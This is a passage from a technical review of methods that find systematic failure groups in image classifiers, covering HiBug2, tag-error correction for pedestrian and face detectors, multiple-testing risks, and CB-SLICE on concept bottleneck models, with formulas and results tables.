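To repair a model, HiBug2 tags a pool of extra images and adds to the training data those that match the worst groups. With 500 extra images, the ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 83.2% for images chosen by HiBug and 81.7% for random ones. Well over half of the gain therefore came from having more data. Choosing the images mattered more for an object detector, whose average precision rose from 65.1% to 68.3% with HiBug2 but only to 65.5% with random images.

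### Attributes from a safety specification

Gannamaneni and colleagues choose the attributes in advance. Developers of safety-critical systems often write an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system has to work. For a car that detects pedestrians, the domain might include pedestrians' age, skin colour and clothing, and whether they are partly hidden. A weakness described in these terms can go straight into a safety assessment, and developers know what kind of data to collect.

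CLIP tags each image by choosing the phrase that fits it best. SliceLine, an algorithm for searching tables of data, then ranks the groups defined by one or two tags. If $e_S$ and $e_D$ are the error rates on the group and on the whole dataset, and $|S|$ and $|D|$ are their sizes, the score is

$$\alpha \, \frac{e_S - e_D}{e_D} - (1 - \alpha) \, \frac{|D| - |S|}{|S|},$$

with $\alpha = 0.95$. In a dataset of 10,000 images with an error rate of 5%, a group of 1,000 with an error rate of 20% scores 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 9 = 2.4. A group of 100 with an error rate of 30% scores only 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 99 = −0.2, because it is so small.

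### How wrong tags hide a weakness

HiBug2's designers argue that a few wrong tags hardly change a group's average performance. This is true if there are only a few, but CLIP makes many mistakes on some attributes. Let $p$ be the share of images tagged with an attribute that really have it, and $q$ the share of images tagged as lacking it that really lack it. As with images that CLIP selects to fit a description, each observed error rate mixes the two true ones, provided that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the tagger's mistakes:

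$$e_{\text{tagged}} = p \, e_{\text{with}} + (1-p) \, e_{\text{without}}, \qquad e_{\text{untagged}} = (1-q) \, e_{\text{with}} + q \, e_{\text{without}}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first shows how much the gap shrinks:

$$e_{\text{tagged}} - e_{\text{untagged}} = (p + q - 1)(e_{\text{with}} - e_{\text{without}}).$$

Suppose a detector misses 40% of pedestrians in dark clothing and 10% of the others, with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.7$. The observed error rate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28% for pedestrians tagged "dark clothing" and 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19% for the rest, so the 30-point gap shrinks to 9 points. Gannamaneni and colleagues usually consider only groups with at least 1.5 times the average error rate. If half of the pedestrians have the tag, the average is 23.5% and the cutoff is about 35%, so the search would miss this weakness.

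Solving the two equations for the true error rate gives the correction:

$$e_{\text{with}} = \frac{q \, e_{\text{tagged}} - (1-p) \, e_{\text{untagged}}}{p + q - 1}.$$

In the example, this is (0.7 × 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.19) / 0.3 = 0.40, which is above the cutoff. To estimate $p$ and $q$, the researchers check 60 images for each tag. For a pair of attributes, they combine the estimates for each attribute, which assumes that CLIP's mistakes on the two are unrelated.

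The correction is unreliable when $p + q$ is close to 1, because the tag then carries almost no information about the image, and dividing by a number near zero turns small sampling errors into large ones. Gannamaneni and colleagues discard groups with such tags. They also derive extra terms for cases where the tagger and the classifier fail on the same images, for instance because a hat is hard to see. Their experiments show that this happens, but they leave the terms out of the search because estimating them would take too much hand labelling.

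### Corrected results for faces and pedestrians

CelebA's own labels make it possible to check the correction. The tested network, a vision transformer, recognised 94.4% of the faces as people. It often classified the others as artifacts, probably because it focused on their hats. The table shows its error rates on four of the seven groups that the method ranked highest.

| People wearing hats | Observed with CLIP's tags | Corrected | True |
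|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Young people | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| People not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| People without beards | 33% | 69% | 51% |

Across all seven groups, the observed rate was wrong by 16 points on average and the corrected rate by 10. The observed rate was always too low, while the corrected rate was too high for six of the seven, probably partly because the groups were chosen for their high corrected scores. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider an overestimate the safer mistake. Without the correction, the top group would have been people with hats and pale skin, which is misleading because CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin in these photographs.

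The researchers then tested three models on pedestrians in street and railway scenes, leaving out those who appeared very small.

| Model and dataset | Overall error rate | Worst group | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 5.7% | Partly hidden, image not blurry | 22.1% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Dark-skinned adults | 10.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young people with dark skin | 100% |

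Some of these figures are unreliable. The published gap for the railway group implies a corrected error rate of about 110%, which the researchers evidently capped at 100%. All five of the worst groups for the Faster R-CNN include the tag "not blurry", which was right only 48% of the time, while "blurry" was right 71% of the time. This makes $p + q - 1$ only 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.09. The correction therefore multiplies the observed gap by about five, and the detector may not actually be weak on sharp images.

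The result for dark-skinned pedestrians has better support, because $p + q - 1$ is 0.50 for skin colour in Cityscapes. All five of SETR's worst groups involved dark skin. But the test images included the Cityscapes training set, so SETR's error rates on new images are probably higher. Tagging a few hundred pedestrians by hand would test the finding without relying on the correction.

### Chance findings

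*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) shows, for tabular data, how quickly the risk of chance findings grows with the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a $1 - 0.95^8$ = 34% chance of at least one. With ten attributes of three tags each, fixing the tags of one, two or three attributes gives 3,675 groups. If none of these groups were a real weakness, such tests would still flag about 184 of them.

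HiBug2's minimum of ten images gives little protection against groups that score low by chance. If a classifier were 78% accurate on every kind of image, it would have no blindspots, but a random group of ten images would still score at least 20 points lower about 4.8% of the time. For a group of 40, the chance is about 0.3%. Chance matters less in the CelebA experiment, where Gannamaneni and colleagues searched at most 162 groups in more than 200,000 images.

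Chung and colleagues' Slice Finder requires a difference to be both statistically significant and large enough. It starts with a limited allowance for false alarms, uses all of it on each test, and gets more after each significant result. This form of alpha-investing limits the expected number of false discoveries to a chosen share of the expected total number of discoveries. Slice Finder tests large groups with short descriptions first, because these are more likely to be real problems. PRIME's check on new images is a simpler safeguard.

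### What a list of attributes leaves out

If nobody lists "chest drain" as an attribute, no search through the tags can find the drain blindspot. Clustering might still group the affected X-rays together, even if nobody can immediately say what they share. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is most serious when developers don't know what to look for. HiBug2's automatic list is broader, but it still depends on which attributes GPT suggests. LADDER instead uses the difference between the classifier's successes and errors to suggest attributes, while Konforti and colleagues use concepts that the classifier predicts.

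The tagging model adds its own blindspots. Rezaei and colleagues warn that PRIME may work poorly on specialised images such as X-rays if the tagging model doesn't suit them. Even a correct tag can be ambiguous. For example, "white" may describe the background instead of the animal.

Separate tags are also poorly suited to expressing relations: "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not convey that a person is in front of the bicycle. GH-ESD, the method of Zhang et al., addresses this for detection and segmentation, where a model locates or outlines individual objects. It examines one object or false alarm at a time instead of marking a whole image as an error, and its hypotheses are whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The researchers tested it on more than 12,000 images in which experts had defined 21 kinds of detection failure. Its precision-at-10 was 0.73, compared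 with 0.63 for HiBug2. Of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses, 74% were related to a true failure, and together they covered 90% of the true failures. For HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations, the figures were 36% and 71%. However, the same language model wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged these matches, so it may have favoured their style.

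## CB-SLICE: tracing errors to concepts the classifier gets wrong

Domino, LADDER and HiBug2 all use an outside model to describe a classifier's failures in words. Konforti and colleagues object that these descriptions have no connection to how the classifier reached its answer. A description can match the failed images even if the classifier failed for some other reason. For example, a method based on automatic captions returned the keyword "native" for one group of women whom a classifier mistook for men.

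CB-SLICE takes its descriptions from the classifier under test. This requires the classifier to be a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone.

### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the older idea of predicting concepts first and the class from them, building it into modern neural networks. One part of the network, $g$, turns an image $x$ into a list of concept predictions, and a second part, $f$, turns that list into a class prediction, $f(g(x))$. For knee X-rays, $g$ might predict bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and $f$ would use them to predict the severity of arthritis. Training requires images labeled with every concept as well as the class.

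Developers can train $f$ on the true concepts, train it on the predictions of an already trained $g$ (sequential training), or train both parts together (joint training). On the knee X-rays, the jointly trained model was slightly more accurate than a standard network. On photographs of 200 bird species, its error rate was 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network and 24.3% for the sequentially trained model.

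Concept bottleneck models are attractive mainly because a person can overwrite a predicted concept and see how the final answer changes. Small corrections can matter a great deal. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that a single wrong concept raised the error in naming the bird species by 25%.

### Choosing the concepts that matter

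CB-SLICE starts with the held-out images that the model misclassified. It scores each concept by how much changing it would be expected to shift the class prediction, using a formula from Shin and colleagues. If $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted probability that concept $i$ is present and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted distribution over classes, the score is

$$T_i = (1 - \hat{c}_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{i=0} \,\|\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\, D(\hat{y}_{i=1} \,\|\, \hat{y}).$$

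Here $\hat{y}_{i=0}$ and $\hat{y}_{i=1}$ are the class predictions after setting the concept to absent and present, respectively. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_l p_l \ln (p_l / q_l)$, measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 if they are the same.

Konforti and colleagues trained $f$ on yes-or-no concept values, so setting a concept to the value the model already predicted should change nothing. Only the term for the opposite value then affects the score. The table shows the score for three possible concept predictions in an example where the model gives a small landbird a 90% probability of being a waterbird.

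| Concept | Probability that it is present | Probability of "waterbird" with the opposite value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium size | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Medium size | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Black bill | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the model predicts a concept wrongly with almost complete confidence. That concept decides the answer, yet it scores lower than a bill colour that hardly matters. The formula does not use the true concept values because Shin and colleagues designed it for new images, whose true values are unknown. CB-SLICE has the true values for its held-out images, and a score based on them would not miss confident mistakes like this one.

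CB-SLICE averages the scores over each class's misclassified images and keeps the top ten concepts per class. On Waterbirds, this gave purer groups than using all the concepts.

### Grouping and naming the errors

The method then converts each remaining concept probability $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.99. It clusters the misclassified images by these numbers with a Gaussian mixture model, adapting Domino's idea of fitting labels and predictions at the same time. The clusters minimise

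$$L = L_{\text{mixture}} + \lambda \,(L_{\text{true}} + L_{\text{predicted}}).$$

The first term is low when the clusters fit the log-odds well. The other two are low when an image's cluster is enough to predict its true concepts and the concepts the model assigned to it. Suppose the model predicts "medium size" for some medium-sized birds and some small ones. The term for true concepts is lower when the two sizes are in separate clusters, but they can be separated only if their other concept scores differ.

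CB-SLICE names a group by reusing the scoring formula, this time to measure how much changing a concept would alter an image's membership in the group. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords. Each keyword includes the model's prediction of whether the concept is present or absent, and comparing this prediction with the true labels shows whether it was right.

CB-SLICE then ranks the groups by the coherence score defined above, which combines shared misprediction and compactness. It multiplies this score by $1 - e^{-N/\tau}$, where $N$ is the size of the group and $\tau$ is a setting, so that very small groups rank lower.

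### Results on four datasets

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known blindspots:

- In Waterbirds, the blindspots are birds on the wrong background.
- In CelebA, the task was to tell men from women. One blindspot is blond men, and the other is a group of women defined by makeup.
- In MetaShift, most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the blindspots are outdoor cats and indoor dogs.
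- In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. The researchers coloured 90% of the pairs (1, 1) red and removed 90% of the pairs (2, 2), which made blindspots of (1, 1) in the usual grey and of (2, 2).

The table gives the precision-at-10 for sequentially trained models. The last column is the expected score from picking ten misclassified images at random from each affected class, calculated from the published group sizes and accuracies.

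| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | – |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

CB-SLICE scored highest on three datasets and tied with GEORGE on MetaShift. Its lead over Domino on Waterbirds is no larger than the variation between runs. With joint training, it scored between 0.83 and 1.00.

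Much of CB-SLICE's advantage comes from clustering only errors, as Konforti and colleagues themselves suggest. Randomly chosen errors beat GEORGE, HiBug2 and Spotlight on nearly every dataset where the comparison is possible. On Waterbirds, about 91% of the misclassified landbirds were on water, so almost any group of them would look like a success.

Blond men are a better test because they accounted for only about 13% of the errors on men. The CelebA score averages two blindspots, so a score of 0.92 means that at least 84% of the top images in the matching group showed blond men. The clustering clearly helped there. The other half of the score is harder to interpret because the paper describes the second blindspot as women with heavy makeup, but its accuracy table marks a contrast in lipstick, with 98.3% accuracy on women wearing it and 68.4% on women without it.

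Konforti and colleagues gave HiBug2 an advantage in this comparison by supplying the true concept labels instead of tags from an outside model. But they had it search all classes together, because groups within one class were too small to score. This was a handicap because a group such as "lake background" then mixes landbirds with the many waterbirds for which a lake is normal.

Across the four datasets, 66% to 90% of all images in the matching groups, including those outside the top ten, belonged to the blindspot, compared with 17% to 51% for Domino. When the researchers replaced the ResNet-18 in the Waterbirds model with a deeper network, DenseNet-121, precision-at-10 hardly changed, but the share of blindspot images in whole groups fell from 70% to 61%.

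Three further experiments used only MNIST-Sum. Adding both concept terms to the clustering gave the best results overall, and replacing the mixture with a linear layer made group membership up to 10 points worse at predicting concepts. The losses levelled off at 5 to 10 groups, and precision stopped improving in the same range. If this holds for real photographs, a developer could use the losses to choose the number of groups without knowing the blindspots.

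### Misread concepts and rare combinations

A bottleneck model can fail in either of its two parts. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on these models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) count the separation between these parts among the models' main benefits for debugging. CB-SLICE uses this separation by checking whether a group's keywords match the true labels.

If the keywords are wrong, the first part misread the image. In one MNIST-Sum group, the model mistook a 3 on the right for a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. The keywords showed that it had predicted a 2 and ruled out a 3. A developer could add more examples of the handwriting styles that cause the confusion.

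If all the keywords are right, the second part made a wrong prediction from correct concepts. For the grey (1, 1) pairs, the model recognised both digits but gave the wrong sum. Each digit was common in other pairs, but (1, 1) without red was rare. The model's design does not explain this failure, because a linear layer can add these digits perfectly. If it gives each possible sum $s$ the score $s(a+b) - s^2/2$ for digits $a$ and $b$, the correct sum always scores highest. Adding more grey (1, 1) pairs to the training data would therefore be a sensible remedy. Better digit recognition would not help, since the digits were already recognised correctly.

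The blond men in CelebA were a similar case. The top group's keywords included "blond hair" and "no big nose", both of which the classifier predicted correctly. About 1.5% of men in the dataset have this combination, compared with 22% of women.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) describes a way to retrain a model after a diagnosis shows that it relies on a concept it should ignore. A user marks the unwanted concept, and the method converts this feedback into labels for individual images, which then guide the retraining.

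### What the error rates show

CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified images, so every group has an error rate of 100%, which can mislead readers about how often the model fails on similar images. In the published results, the model got all 25 grey (1, 1) pairs wrong, so that group reflects a complete failure. But the model was right on 93.2% of the (3, 3) pairs with sequential training and 95.2% with joint training, so the misread 3s come from at most 17 of 250 such pairs.

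Another reported discovery, in which the model read (0, 2) as (0, 0), is even weaker, because the model got 97.2% of those pairs right and made only seven errors. These groups may point to unusual handwriting that deserves attention, but neither shows that the model is bad at adding 3 and 3 or 0 and 2. For any returned group, a developer would still have to measure accuracy on all the images that match the keywords.

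### How faithful are the explanations?

Konforti and colleagues describe their explanations as faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects how a model reached its answer, not merely one that people find convincing. They warn that claims that a model is inherently interpretable need testing, and they recommend judging faithfulness by degree.

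There is good reason to expect some faithfulness here, because the class prediction depends on the image only through the concepts, so an error must come from the concepts or from what the model does with them. Using yes-or-no values strengthens this argument. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the number representing a concept can also carry other information. For example, a score of 0.73 for "black bill" might also encode something about the background, which $f$ could learn to use. A yes-or-no value leaves much less room for this, although a single one can still signal the answer in a two-class task.

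The choice of keywords is a weaker part of the method, because CB-SLICE picks them for their effect on group membership, not on the class prediction. The first step favours concepts that influence the class, but a keyword may still describe what the errors have in common without having caused them.

A direct test would replace the wrong keywords in a group with their true values and count how many class predictions become correct. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this kind of intervention to check whether a model relies on its concepts. Konforti and colleagues instead support their claim with example groups and compare the groups' keywords with those from Domino and the caption-based method.

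Even a correct keyword may not identify the original cause of an error. In one Waterbirds group, the model misclassified landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size", an understandable mistake because about 94% of birds with that label are waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues argue that the background alone cannot be responsible, since the model classifies about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. But the part of the model that predicts size is an ordinary neural network, and it may have learned to predict "medium size" for birds on water. The background would then still cause the error, through the size prediction. Putting the same birds on land would show whether the predicted size depends on the background.

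The explanations also depend on the concept labels. The bird labels are preprocessed as in Koh and colleagues, who used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concepts. A correct concept prediction for a bird that looks unusual for its species can therefore count as a mistake.

For MetaShift, CLIP supplied the concept labels, so CB-SLICE relied on the kind of outside model it was meant to avoid. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) trained a bottleneck model on CLIP's labels for images of coloured shapes. It predicted 99% of the classes correctly but only 56% of the true concepts. When trained on the correct labels with 25% random noise, it got 98% of the concepts right. The random mistakes largely cancelled out, but CLIP's mistakes followed patterns that the model learned. CLIP should label photographs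 of cats and dogs more accurately than abstract shapes, but high class accuracy would not prove that its concept labels were right.

### A different classifier to debug

Most deployed classifiers are not concept bottleneck models. Konforti and colleagues suggest that developers can train one as a tool for finding failures, or build one on top of an existing network. But the concept bottleneck model's blindspots may differ considerably from those of the original classifier, as the accuracy results in the paper's tests show.

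| Blindspot | Ordinary network | Bottleneck, sequential | Bottleneck, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Blond men | 95.6% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| Outdoor cats | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Indoor dogs | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

CB-SLICE's best result on photographs concerns a weakness that the ordinary network barely has, since that network was only about three points less accurate on blond men than on other men. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) had already used concepts to explain mistakes by ordinary classifiers. Its method looks for the concept changes that would correct a misclassified image, but it explains mistakes it is given rather than dividing a whole dataset's errors into groups.

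*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a further obstacle. Labelling every image for every concept is expensive, but in versions without such labels it is harder to define what overwriting a concept means. A developer who already has reliable concept labels can also measure an ordinary classifier's accuracy on each combination of them directly, as HiBug2 does with its tags. CB-SLICE also distinguishes misreading an image from drawing the wrong conclusion from it, which those accuracies alone cannot do.
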